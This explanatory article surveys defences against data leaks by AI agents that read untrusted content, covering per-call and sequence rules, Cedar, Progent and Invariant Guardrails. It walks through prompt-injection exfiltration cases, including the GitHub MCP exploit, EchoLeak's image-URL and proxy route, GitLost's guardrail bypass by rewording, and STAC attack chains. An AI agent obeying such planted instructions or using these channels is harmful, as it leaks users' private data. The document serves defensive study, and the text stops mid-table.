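# Security rules over sequences of AI agent tool calls: stopping data leaks after an agent reads untrusted content

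## Tool calls, planted instructions and what a single-call check can see

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading a mailbox, sending a message, opening a web page or moving a file. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in it. A model that follows those instructions may send private data to someone who has no right to it, and may do so through a series of steps that its owner permits individually. Developers therefore use ordinary program code to check each proposed step against a set of rules before the tool runs. Some rules apply to the proposed step alone. Others also depend on what the agent did earlier, because sending a message after reading the mailbox may leak data even if each step is harmless by itself.

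### The agent loop

The model produces only text. Part of that text can be a *tool call*, a request to run a named function with arguments, such as `send_email(to, body)`. The *harness*, an ordinary program around the model, runs the function and returns the result. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle as a short algorithm. The user's request is the first observation, $o_0$. At step $i$, the agent takes the previous observation and produces an action, $c_i = \mathcal{A}(o_{i-1})$. If the action is a tool call, the environment executes it and returns a new observation, $o_i = \mathcal{E}(c_i)$. The run ends when the action is a completion signal or when the loop reaches a fixed maximum number of steps. The agent and environment both keep state, so something the agent read at step 2 can still affect what it does at step 9.

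A *trace* is the ordered record of a run. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), the trace consists of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, and excludes the model's internal reasoning.

Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so $o_0$ is safe, but that an attacker may control any later observation. *Indirect prompt injection* is the placing of instructions in content the agent will read, for example an email that tells it to forward the inbox to an outside address. An agent may follow such instructions because, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives much the same explanation in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He coined the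 term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. He adds that the behaviour varies from run to run, so a planted instruction that failed yesterday may work today.

If the instruction works and private data reaches someone not entitled to it, the result is *exfiltration*.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An agent is open to this attack when it has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data. This is true whatever the developer intended each tool for.

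Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, [C] it changes state or communicates externally. Property [C] is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers an agent that can delete files but can't send anything. Meta defines a new session as one that starts with a fresh context window (the text the model works from). If a job needs all three in one session, the agent should be supervised by a human or some other reliable check.

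A mail assistant might have three tools: `read_inbox`, `send_email` and `fetch_url`, which opens a web page. `read_inbox` supplies two of the three ingredients, because the inbox holds private mail and anyone can send a message to it. This makes it a *source*, a tool that brings in untrusted or private data. `send_email` is a *sink*, a tool that can send data out or change something outside. `fetch_url` reads web pages, but it is also a sink, because the agent can put private text in the address it requests and the server will receive it. Willison warns that any tool that can make a web request can leak data this way, even one that only loads an image.

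Meta describes a nearly identical case, in which a spam message instructs a hypothetical Email-Bot to gather the inbox's contents and mail them to the attacker. To prevent this, the bot could process mail only from trusted senders, run without any private data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a human has checked the draft. The first two options would remove most of a mail assistant's usefulness, which leaves restricting what it sends. Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the open web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it touches internal systems, which is already a rule about the order of events.

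### A check outside the model

Telling the model never to forward private mail may not prevent a leak, because the planted text influences the same model that has to obey the instruction. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for putting the control outside the model. The model can affect the outside world only through the program that invokes its tools, so designers can treat the model as untrusted and decide at that boundary which calls to allow. Checks in each tool's code would also resist a persuasive email, but AWS considers them hard to audit once there are many tools.

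Code in this position is a *reference monitor*. Every tool call must pass through it, and it can refuse any of them. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that "the model is never the control" in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They rank refusal by default at each tool call as the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. A monitor can't stop calls that bypass it. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) acknowledge this limit in *AEGIS*, saying that their firewall for tool calls offers no defence against calls made outside the client software it instruments.

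The simplest thing a reference monitor can apply is a *per-call policy*, a rule that decides on the proposed call and its arguments alone. Cedar, an open-source authorization language that AWS developed, is a common way to write one. A policy for the mail assistant in Cedar's style could read:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read_inbox", resource);
permit (principal, action == Action::"fetch_url", resource);

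permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.input.to like "*@ourfirm.example" };
```

In Cedar, the principal is whoever the agent acts for, the action is the tool, and `context.input` holds the arguments that the model supplied. The assistant may read mail, open pages, and write to addresses inside the firm. Cedar denies any call that no `permit` rule matches. A `forbid` rule overrides a `permit`, and rule order doesn't matter.

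Cedar policies have no loops or stateful operations, so evaluation finishes quickly, and an analysis tool can translate a whole policy set into logical formulas and prove things about it. This analysis can catch mistakes that people miss. AWS gives the example of a `permit` that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", which no request can satisfy. It also shows an edit that looks stricter because it adds a condition to an exception, but allows orders the old version refused. A policy can also combine arguments that the model wrote with facts the model cannot alter, such as a customer tier read from a signed login token.

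Single-call checks work best when the harm is in the call's arguments. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise customer feedback but instead emits a database query ending in a command to delete the audit log. A check can refuse that query without knowing what came before it. AEGIS extracts every string from a call's arguments and scans it against 22 patterns for threats such as malicious SQL, shell commands and paths that lead out of a permitted folder. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite its developers put together, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 benign calls, all of them legitimate database queries containing an "or". The developers concede that results on their own suite of known attack types are weak evidence of how AEGIS would handle new ones. Only one of the 22 patterns and two of the 48 attacks concern exfiltration.

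According to AWS, one advantage of Cedar is that identical requests always get the same decision, regardless of system state. This helps auditors, but it also means that when two runs make the same call, the policy must give both the same decision, even if the steps leading to it were innocent in only one of them.

### Five runs and three rules

Five short runs of the mail assistant show what follows from this.

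- **Run A.** The user asks for a reply to a colleague. The assistant reads the inbox and emails the colleague.
- **Run B.** The assistant reads the inbox, which contains a planted instruction, and emails the inbox to an outsider.
- **Run C.** The user dictates a message to an outside client. The assistant sends it without reading anything.
- **Run D.** The assistant reads a planted instruction in the inbox and fetches a web address with private data written into it.
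- **Run E.** The user asks for a reply to an outside client. The assistant reads the inbox and emails the client.

Runs A, C and E are ordinary work, while B and D are leaks. The first rule in the table is the Cedar policy above. The second is a *sequence rule*, which decides based on what happened earlier in the trace. The third combines their conditions, refusing an email only when the recipient is external and the assistant has already read the inbox.

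| Run | Only internal recipients | No email after reading the inbox | No outside email after reading the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read, reply to colleague | allows | **wrongly stops** | allows |
| B: planted instruction, email to outsider | stops | stops | stops |
| C: email to client, nothing read | **wrongly stops** | allows | allows |
| D: planted instruction, data in web address | **misses** | **misses** | **misses** |
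| E: read, reply to client | **wrongly stops** | **wrongly stops** | **wrongly stops** |

The combined rule wrongly stops one call, while each of the other rules wrongly stops two. Enforcing the first two rules side by side would instead require each call to satisfy both, so A, C and E would all fail.

None of the three rules can distinguish run E from run B, because the two runs match in tool name, order and type of recipient. In both, the agent reads the inbox and then emails someone outside, but the user wanted one email and an attacker wanted the other. Telling them apart requires some record of where the recipient and the text came from, which systems that attach security labels to data try to keep.

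A firm could also replace "internal" with a list of known clients, which is Meta's trusted-recipients option. A per-call policy is then enough to allow C and E while still blocking B. This is a good rule for a business with a stable client list. However, somebody has to maintain the list, the rule blocks the first email to every new client, and it fails if an attacker controls a listed address.

Run D gets past all three rules because they cover only email. The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a similar leak in Google's Antigravity coding tool, where a poisoned web page led the agent to send credentials out by browsing to a malicious site (Willison, posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”, 2025). Forbidding `fetch_url` after `read_inbox` would stop D, but it would also stop the assistant from opening a link that a colleague had sent. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests a narrower rule that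 allows it to visit addresses returned by trusted sources but none that it constructed itself. This rule also depends on the run's history, because the monitor has to know which addresses appeared in earlier results.

### Rule languages centred on the current call

Some engines keep a little state, which puts them between a fixed Cedar policy and a full sequence rule. One is Progent, built by Shi and colleagues. Its rules allow or forbid a named tool subject to conditions on the arguments. `forbid` rules apply first, and a call that matches no rule returns an error message instead of a result. The running example in the Progent paper resembles run B. A user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent tries, but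 the policy has no rule that allows `send_email`, so the call fails and the agent goes on to post the summary.

Earlier steps can affect Progent's decisions by changing its policy, but each rule still describes only the current call. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and can propose a revision after a tool result. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can hold, then compares the two versions. If the revision allows no call that the old policy refused, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, a person or an automated system must approve it.

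This approach can do better than all three rules in the table. If the user in run E names the client in the request, the first policy can permit that one address, and Progent would allow E and block B. If the client's address appears only in the inbox, the agent needs a wider permission based on untrusted text. An attacker would ask for the same thing, so the approver has to decide. Shi and colleagues also leave out of scope any attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as planted text that steers the agent towards one of several valid products.

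Progent was tested on AgentDojo, the usual test set for such defences. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, simulates an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a task with an attacker's planted goal. After each run, ordinary code inspects the state of the simulated environment to check whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met. AgentDojo remains in use: *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations in it, and *StepGuard* (2026) uses it alongside AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer and more open-ended tasks.

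On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy, without later updates, cut it to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from working out in advance what the user's task required. The agent and the policy writer were both GPT-4o, an old model now, and the approver accepted every request to widen the policy, which made the test harder for Progent. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but isn't robust, so they want each defence tested against attacks adapted to it.

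*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a different form of rule, made up of a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, a bank transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user. The paper's definition of a rule triggered by an action requires only the current state and the proposed action. The code behind a check can receive the whole run so far, so a developer could write a history test in Python, but the rule language has no terms for one. One of the paper's rules for coding agents does catch a flow from source to sink, by flagging a program that requests a page from an unlisted site and then prints the content. This works because the agent submits both steps in a single tool call. If the agent fetched the page in one call and printed it in the next, neither call would meet both conditions.

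Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, pass budgets and past calls to the policy evaluator, mostly to limit rates and retries. In their replays of scripted tool calls, with faults and misuse added, the strictest policies blocked 68% of the injected unsafe actions and the loosest blocked none, while task success fell from 36% to 7%. The size of that drop may not carry over to real agents, because the baseline was already low and a task with any policy violation did not count as a success. Kekatos and colleagues say the typical rule in this family inspects the pending call "and, at most, a flag set earlier in the session". They grant that enough custom code can encode a check on a finite history, but object that every application then does it differently, in code that is hard to audit or reuse.

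### What any monitor can enforce

The "no email after reading" rule is much older than language-model agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a bad one. His first example forbids sending a message after reading a file. He draws it as a machine with two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the machine to the second state, which has no transition for a send, so the monitor halts a program that then tries to send. Replacing his file read with `read_inbox` and his send with `send_email` gives the second rule in the table. The third needs only an extra condition on the recipient.

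Schneider proved that every policy such a monitor can enforce is a *safety property*, meaning that some bad thing never happens. Write $\Gamma$ for the set of acceptable runs. It is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ outside it goes irreparably wrong after some finite number of steps:

$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

Here $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps and $\tau$ is any continuation. Once the assistant in run B has mailed the inbox to an outsider, nothing it does afterwards makes the run acceptable. Basin et al. (2012) restate the result and classify history-based access-control policies, which include sequence rules, as enforceable.

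"The assistant eventually answers every client" lies outside it. Any unfinished run might still go on to include the answer, so there is no step at which the monitor could declare a violation. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since a missed deadline is a definite event. Halting the assistant at that moment still sends no reply. A monitor of this kind can stop a run at the first bad step, and it cannot make a good thing happen. (Monitors with the power to insert actions of their own can enforce somewhat more.)

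Information flow falls outside the class for a different reason. Whether anything passed from the inbox into an email depends on what the email would have said had the inbox been different, and a monitor can observe only the run that took place. According to Schneider, mechanisms that claim to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that rules it out, and such a policy can refuse harmless runs. "No email after reading the inbox" is one such policy. It blocks every flow from the mailbox into later email, but it also blocks run A's reply to a colleague, which may contain nothing private.

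## Two demonstrated data leaks and a set of attack chains built from permitted calls

Researchers have produced leaks like run B in products already in use, through calls that the owner had good reason to permit. One well-documented case involved GitHub, where developers keep code in public or private repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, showed that a stranger could extract a developer's private data by writing on a public page.

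### A public issue and a private repository

In the demonstration, a user connects Claude Desktop, an application in which Anthropic's models can call tools, to GitHub's official MCP server. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way of offering tools to an agent, and this server lets the agent act on GitHub with the user's access. The user owns several private repositories and a public one containing a small Pacman game. Anyone can open an *issue* on a public repository, normally to report a bug. The attacker opens one containing planted instructions, which have no effect until the user asks the agent to look through the open issues.

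The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, then went through three steps, each of which may have taken several calls.

| Step | What the agent did | Grounds for a per-call refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the open issues in the public repository | None, because the user asked for this |
| 2 | Read data from the user's private repositories | None, if the user also wants help with private code |
| 3 | Opened a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository, with the private data in it | Weak, because coding agents open pull requests all the time |

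The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. A policy that scans outgoing text at step 3 for the recognisable formats of passwords and access keys would miss a sentence about moving abroad. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, and a user who read the pull request before approving it would probably have stopped the leak. However, Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. No tool malfunctioned, so GitHub could not remove the problem by patching its server.

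Invariant Labs proposes a sequence rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. The monitor compares each repository call with the earlier ones and blocks it if the owner or repository name has changed. In this attack, the rule blocks the call at step 2, before any private data enters the model's context. A per-call policy that named the Pacman repository would have had the same effect, but someone would have had to know in advance which repository the user would ask about, whereas the sequence rule takes the repository from the first call.

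The rule also blocks any legitimate job that spans two repositories, such as copying a fix from a library into the application that uses it, or checking whether a bug reported in a public project comes from a private component. It even blocks comparing two public repositories, where there is nothing to leak. A narrower rule would refuse writes to a public repository once the agent has read a private one. This blocks step 3 and still allows reading, but it also prevents the agent from publishing release notes for privately developed code. The monitor would also need data on which repositories are public, which the call's arguments don't include. Because this rule lets private data into the agent's context, every other sink needs its own rule.

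A very similar leak appeared in 2026, this time with no user present. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs agents automatically inside an organisation's repositories. An outsider could obtain data from the organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in one of its public ones. In the demonstration, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the issue was written to look like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents publicly. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change of wording got past them.

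GitHub had designed the service to keep secrets such as authentication tokens away from the agent, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), but this doesn't protect the contents of a repository that the agent is allowed to read. A per-call limit could protect those contents in many of these workflows, because a workflow usually has one fixed job. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that restricts an agent to named repositories. If the agent only sorts issues in one public repository, naming that repository lets the policy refuse step 2. However, the setting covers all repositories by default, according to GitHub's documentation. The researchers advise granting only the permissions a job needs and limiting what the agent can disclose publicly, as reported by InfoQ (2026).

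### EchoLeak: a leak with no sending tool

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's work. Before the model writes an answer, a retrieval step searches the user's mail, files and chats for relevant material and adds it to the context. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found that a single email from outside the company could turn this into a leak. Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May, and in June it became public as EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711 in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from it:

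1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing planted instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and the retrieval step brings in the email alongside internal material.
3. The model writes an answer that includes an image, and the image's web address contains private data.
4. The employee's browser or mail program tries to load the image, and this request carries the data to the attacker.

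Only step 2 resembles a tool call. A per-call policy has no reason to refuse it, since Copilot is meant to search the employee's mail and files. A sequence rule doesn't help either, because no later tool call follows that it could refuse. Copilot had no tool for sending email on its own. Step 3 produces only text, and in step 4 the client software loads an image as it would on any web page. A reference monitor placed on the tool calls would log one permitted search and miss the image request that carried the data out. This leak is harder to block than the one in run D, where the private data went out through `fetch_url`, a tool that a broader rule could have covered.

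A rule could act earlier by keeping internal documents out of any context that already contains outside email. Reddy and Gujral recommend this kind of separation, though they accept that it would make Copilot miss relevant information. They say Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some contexts. Under a strict version of the rule, an employee couldn't ask some ordinary questions, such as whether a client's latest email agrees with the contract on file.

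A rule could also treat the answer itself as a sink. Once outside email has entered the context, the client would display answers without external links or images. This is still a sequence rule, but it has to run where the answer is displayed, so a monitor on the tools cannot enforce it. The employee would lose some useful links, such as one to a supplier's order page.

Microsoft already had two protections. Copilot removed external links from answers, but its filter missed links written in an alternative form. The page also had a Content Security Policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load images. This works like a per-call policy with a fixed recipient list. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any outside address it received. Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub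 repositories* (2025) describes a similar route out of GitHub Copilot Chat, through the proxy GitHub uses to load images. A fixed list of destinations therefore protects data only if none of the listed destinations will forward the data elsewhere.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products.

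The same threat analysis describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that is more like run D. A planted email led the agent to collect data from a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent itself made the outgoing request, so a monitor inside OpenAI's service could have blocked it, but one on the customer's side could not. The request left from OpenAI's servers and might never appear in the customer's logs.

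### How STAC builds and tests its chains

These cases show that such leaks are possible, but not how readily agents go along with a harmful series of calls. Li, He and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining), using 483 attack chains. The attacker is the user, perhaps someone who has taken over an employee's account, and plants nothing in the content the agent reads. The harms also go beyond leaks. In one chain, the agent compresses an important document into an archive, deletes the original as a duplicate, and then deletes all archives to free up space, which destroys the only remaining copy.

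The researchers generated the chains automatically. GPT-4.1 received a description of a simulated environment and a target type of failure, then planned a chain of two to six calls. Every call except the last had to look harmless by itself. A second GPT-4.1 component ran each call in the environment, compared the result with the plan, and repaired calls that failed. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then worked backwards from the checked calls and wrote innocent-looking user messages that would lead to each call except the last. The researchers used four complex environments extended from AgentDojo, which cover banking, travel, office work and spam filtering, and 62 simpler environments.

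The agent under test received a fabricated conversation in which it had already carried out the early steps. An attacking model then had up to three turns to get it to make the final call. Li and colleagues defend this setup by arguing that someone with access to the account could forge such a history. Their success rate therefore measures how often agents complete a chain already in progress.

The attack reached its goal in 80.0% of cases at the first attempt and 91.2% by the third, averaged over eight models. GPT-4.1 and its mini version, Qwen3-32B, two Llama 3 models, Mistral-Large and Mistral-Small all ended above 90%. Magistral-Small ended at 77.8%, which Li and colleagues attribute to its sometimes being unable to finish the task. GPT-4.1 also judged whether each attack had succeeded, and there was no human check or repeat run. The set contains only chains that worked in the environment,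 which may also favour the attacker.

Much of this success doesn't depend on the sequence. On the 390 chains from the four complex environments, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time. When the attacker dropped the earlier steps and pursued the same goal in a single message, the attack still succeeded 72.8% of the time, so the fabricated history added about 22 percentage points.

The results also don't measure how a per-call policy would perform, because Li and colleagues didn't run one. They argue that access-control lists would miss these attacks because they check each call in isolation. This seems right for the early calls but doubtful for the last one, which their design allows to be openly harmful. A policy that required a person to confirm every bulk deletion would have interrupted the archive example. When Kekatos and colleagues later replayed the chains through a rule monitor,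 most of its warnings came only at the final call.

The attacker in these tests also knew a lot, including the full list of tools and the data in the environment. Li and colleagues ran a second test on working MCP tools for files and web browsing, in which the attacker saw only the tool descriptions and had to discover the rest. The success rate against GPT-4.1 fell to 35.5%, while an attacker who improvised without a prepared chain succeeded 12.5% of the time. The comparison covers only 32 tasks, but it is probably the better guide to what an outsider could do.

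Each defence tested adds text to the agent's system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. The figures below are attack success rates against GPT-4.1.

| Defence | First attempt | After three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's text with a special character | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| List ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise what the user has been working towards | 79.3% | 87.0% |
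| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Follow guidelines drawn from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Asking the model to weigh harms and benefits, one of the researchers' own proposals, helped most at first, but two more turns from the attacker removed most of the gain. ToolShield held up better, but more than three-quarters of attacks still succeeded. On three other models, the final attack success rate was between 74.3% and 92.5% with the four defences other than ToolShield. The model still decides whether to make the call under all of these defences, so they are not reference monitors and the results are not evidence against using one.

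Unexpectedly, an attacker who knew the exact wording of the defence did 7 to 10 points worse than one who didn't. The informed attacker argued with the defence, for instance by calling the request hypothetical, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. Carrying on with the conversation instead worked better.

All eight models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the 91.2% shouldn't be used as an estimate for current models. The revised version of the paper, which cites work from 2026, adds no newer models. It mentions a later test of MAGE, a guardrail that keeps a running memory of safety-relevant events in a trace. MAGE greatly reduced STAC's success, but the test replayed fixed chains, and an attacker who adapts to the guardrail may do better.

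### Order, origin and running totals

A per-call policy can fail because the harm lies in the order of events. An agent may be allowed to read private code and to write to a public page, but writing to the page after reading the code can leak it. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) give a similar example in *ToolGuardian*, where network access suits a weather query but becomes unsafe once the agent has read sensitive local data. In their tests on 20 scenarios they wrote themselves, removing the rules about combinations of calls made the system's decisions substantially worse. A missing event can matter too. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a deletion can be dangerous because no one approved it. For simple cases like these, a monitor needs only a few flags recording whether each relevant event has happened.

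In other cases, the harm depends on where an argument came from. A per-call policy treats a bank transfer the same way whether the user typed the account number or the model copied it from a forged invoice. The order of calls can also be the same, as in runs B and E, so a flag doesn't help and the monitor needs a record of where the account number came from. The one-repository rule on GitHub doesn't require such a record, but it also blocks harmless work.

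Harm can also accumulate over many calls. A policy that blocks transfers above $1,000 will allow ten transfers of $900. A support agent allowed to look up and email one customer's record at a time could, over enough calls, send out the whole customer database. Kekatos and colleagues note that switching a physical device may be dangerous if it was last switched too recently. To catch these cases, the monitor has to keep a count or a sum, often with a clock so that old events eventually stop counting. It also has to store this state across sessions, or an attacker can reset it by starting a new one.

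A per-call policy is enough when the current call contains everything needed to recognise the harm. For an agent that sends payslips, the policy can use a fixed list that matches each employee to one address and block any other address, whatever the agent has read. The policy must also check which payslip is attached, since a list of recipients alone would let the agent send one employee's payslip to another.

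## Invariant Guardrails: a rule that forbids one call after another

The third rule in the mail assistant's table, which refuses outside email once the assistant has read the inbox, takes only a few lines in Invariant Guardrails. This is an open-source rule engine from Invariant Labs, the firm behind the GitHub demonstration. Invariant Labs used nearly the same rule to introduce the engine in its launch announcement. With the variables renamed and the comments removed, it is:

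```
raise "External email to unknown address" if:
    (read: ToolCall) -> (send: ToolCall)
    read is tool:get_inbox
    send is tool:send_email({
        to: ".*@[^ourcompany.com$].*"
    })
```

Each indented line or block is a condition, and the rule raises its error when a trace meets all of them. The pattern for the `to` argument has a mistake that lets some outside addresses through.

### The parts of a rule

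`(read: ToolCall)` declares a variable, `read`, that can stand for any tool call in the trace. The condition `read is tool:get_inbox` narrows it to calls to `get_inbox`. A variable can also have the type `ToolOutput`, for the result of a call, or `Message`, for text from the user, the model or the developer.

The braces hold argument patterns. A pattern can be an exact value, a regular expression (a compact notation for describing text) or a kind of content, such as `<LOCATION>`. Invariant Labs' *Tool Calls* explains that the engine checks only the arguments the rule names. If `send_email` also has a `bcc` field, a rule that names only `to` won't detect an attacker's address in `bcc`.

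The arrow `->` requires the first event to come before the second, with any number of steps between them. The operator `~>` requires the second event to come immediately after the first, which is useful for pairing a call with its own result. However, `~>` is a poor choice for stopping leaks, because a single harmless step between the read and the send breaks the match, and an attacker can use planted instructions to add that step. The two operators are easy to confuse. Invariant Labs' *Securing Agents with Rules* has `->` in the code of an inbox rule but `~>` in the explanation below it.

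Rules can also call detectors, functions that check text for some property. `pii` detects personal information, and `secrets` detects text in the format of an access key. `prompt_injection` uses a classifier, a model trained to recognise planted instructions. Rules can also use a `count` condition to catch repetition, for example to raise an error when an agent allocates a third virtual machine.

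### How the engine finds a match

The language comes from a 2024 workshop paper. Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, treat a trace as a list $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$ and a rule as a set of variables $V$ with a set of conditions $C$. The rule applies if there is some way to assign trace elements to the variables that makes every condition true:

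$$\exists f: V \to \{t_1, \dots, t_n\}\;\; \forall c \in C:\; c(f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)) = 1$$

Run B, in which a planted instruction makes the assistant email the inbox to an outsider, has four elements up to the leak: the user's request ($t_1$), the `get_inbox` call ($t_2$), its result ($t_3$) and the `send_email` call ($t_4$). With two tool calls and two variables, there are four possible assignments. Only `read` $= t_2$ and `send` $= t_4$ gives the right tools in the right order, so whether the rule matches depends on the recipient pattern. In run C, where the assistant reads nothing, no assignment matches the rule, so the email goes out.

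Trying every assignment takes a lot of computation as runs grow, because $n$ calls and $k$ variables give $n^k$ assignments. With 200 calls and three variables, that is 8 million checks. The engine avoids much of this work by computing partial matches in advance, so a new call needs only the remaining checks.

One match is enough to raise the error, so a rule can block a call it was meant to allow. *Invariant Agent Stack*, an older guide to the software from Invariant Labs, includes an example rule that lets the agent write only to an email's sender after retrieving that email. This looks like a good way to allow run E, the wanted reply to an outside client. But if the agent retrieves one email from Alice and one from Bob, then replies to Alice, the engine can assign Bob's email to the first variable, find that Alice is not its sender, and raise the error. If the attacker's email is the only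 one retrieved, the rule allows the agent to reply to the attacker and include any private data it has picked up from other tools.

### How Gateway stops the call

The engine only reports a match. To act on it, developers can route the agent's traffic through Invariant Gateway, a proxy that sits between the agent and the model provider. Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Gateway* describes the sequence:

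1. The harness sends the current context to Gateway, which applies the rules to it.
2. Gateway passes the context to the model.
3. The model's response comes back, and Gateway applies the rules again, this time including any tool calls in the response.
4. If a rule fires, Gateway returns an HTTP error in place of the response.

In step 4, the harness never receives the proposed `send_email` call, so it can't run it. The error identifies the rule and the parts of the trace that matched. The developer decides what happens next. Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) suggests returning the error to the model or asking a person to confirm the action. Gateway can also relay MCP traffic.

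Gateway applies the rules to the context in each request, so they can use only the history in that context. Some harnesses shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary. This could remove the `get_inbox` call but leave private text in the summary, and the rule would no longer match.

### What the arrow tests

The `->` operator checks only that one event comes before another. It doesn't track whether data passes between them, although Invariant Labs calls it the "flow operator". Balunović and colleagues define $a \to b$ as true when $t_i = a$ and $t_j = b$ for some $i < j$. In an example from Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules*, the rule fires when the user writes a message containing the word "send" and the agent later calls `send_email`, whether or not anything from the message ends up in the email.

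The rule therefore uses the order of calls as a substitute for influence, treating everything the agent read earlier as a possible cause of what it does later. It is one of the stricter substitutes for tracking information flow that Schneider described. If the other conditions are right, the rule blocks every outside email once the inbox read is in the trace, however the attacker words the planted text.

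The rule also blocks legitimate work. It blocks run E's reply and every later outside email in the session, even one that the user dictates in full an hour afterwards, because neither operator has a time limit.

Invariant Labs' *Reference for Rule Writing* contains a sample trace that shows the drawback well, although the firm presents it as a leak for the rule to catch. A user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and email them to Alice. The notes include Alice's credit card number. The agent looks up her Gmail address and sends one sentence about the meeting, without the card number. The rule fires because the notes contained personal information and the address is outside the company. A company might well want to stop this email, since it names a client's representative, but the rule would also have stopped an email that said only "the meeting is over".

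Choosing the events more carefully can reduce how often the rule blocks legitimate calls. If the first variable is a `ToolOutput` instead of a `ToolCall`, the rule won't fire when the model proposes reading the inbox and sending an email in the same response, before it has read any mail. Narrowing the sink can help even more. Balunović and colleagues describe an agent that summarises customer feedback from a spreadsheet and sends the summary to its own user on Slack. An attacker's feedback asks the agent to include a link with the document's contents encoded in the address. When Slack fetches the link to build a preview, it sends those contents to the attacker's server. The researchers extracted data this way from two widely used agent systems, whose providers then fixed the fault.

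A rule about outside recipients would miss this leak, since the message goes to the right person. The researchers' rule instead forbids sending a Slack message with link previews on after the agent has read a Google document or spreadsheet. The agent can still send the summary with previews off, so the user loses very little, though clicking the link would still leak the data. Because the rule tests for `link_preview: true` and Slack turns previews on by default, a call that omits the argument might not be blocked unless the tool always sets it.

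Telling run E from run B still requires knowing what influenced the call, which provenance rules such as those in FORGE try to establish.

### Any inbox read, or only a suspicious one

Invariant Labs' guide to securing agents offers a less restrictive rule for the inbox:

```
raise "Email after a suspicious inbox" if:
    (inbox: ToolOutput) -> (send: ToolCall)
    inbox is tool:get_inbox
    send is tool:send_email
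    prompt_injection(inbox.content)
```

This version fires only if the detector finds planted instructions in the inbox. The table compares it with the launch rule, assuming the recipient pattern is correct.

| Run | Outside email after any inbox read | Any email after a suspicious inbox |
|---|---|---|
| A: read, reply to colleague | allows | allows, unless the detector raises a false alarm |
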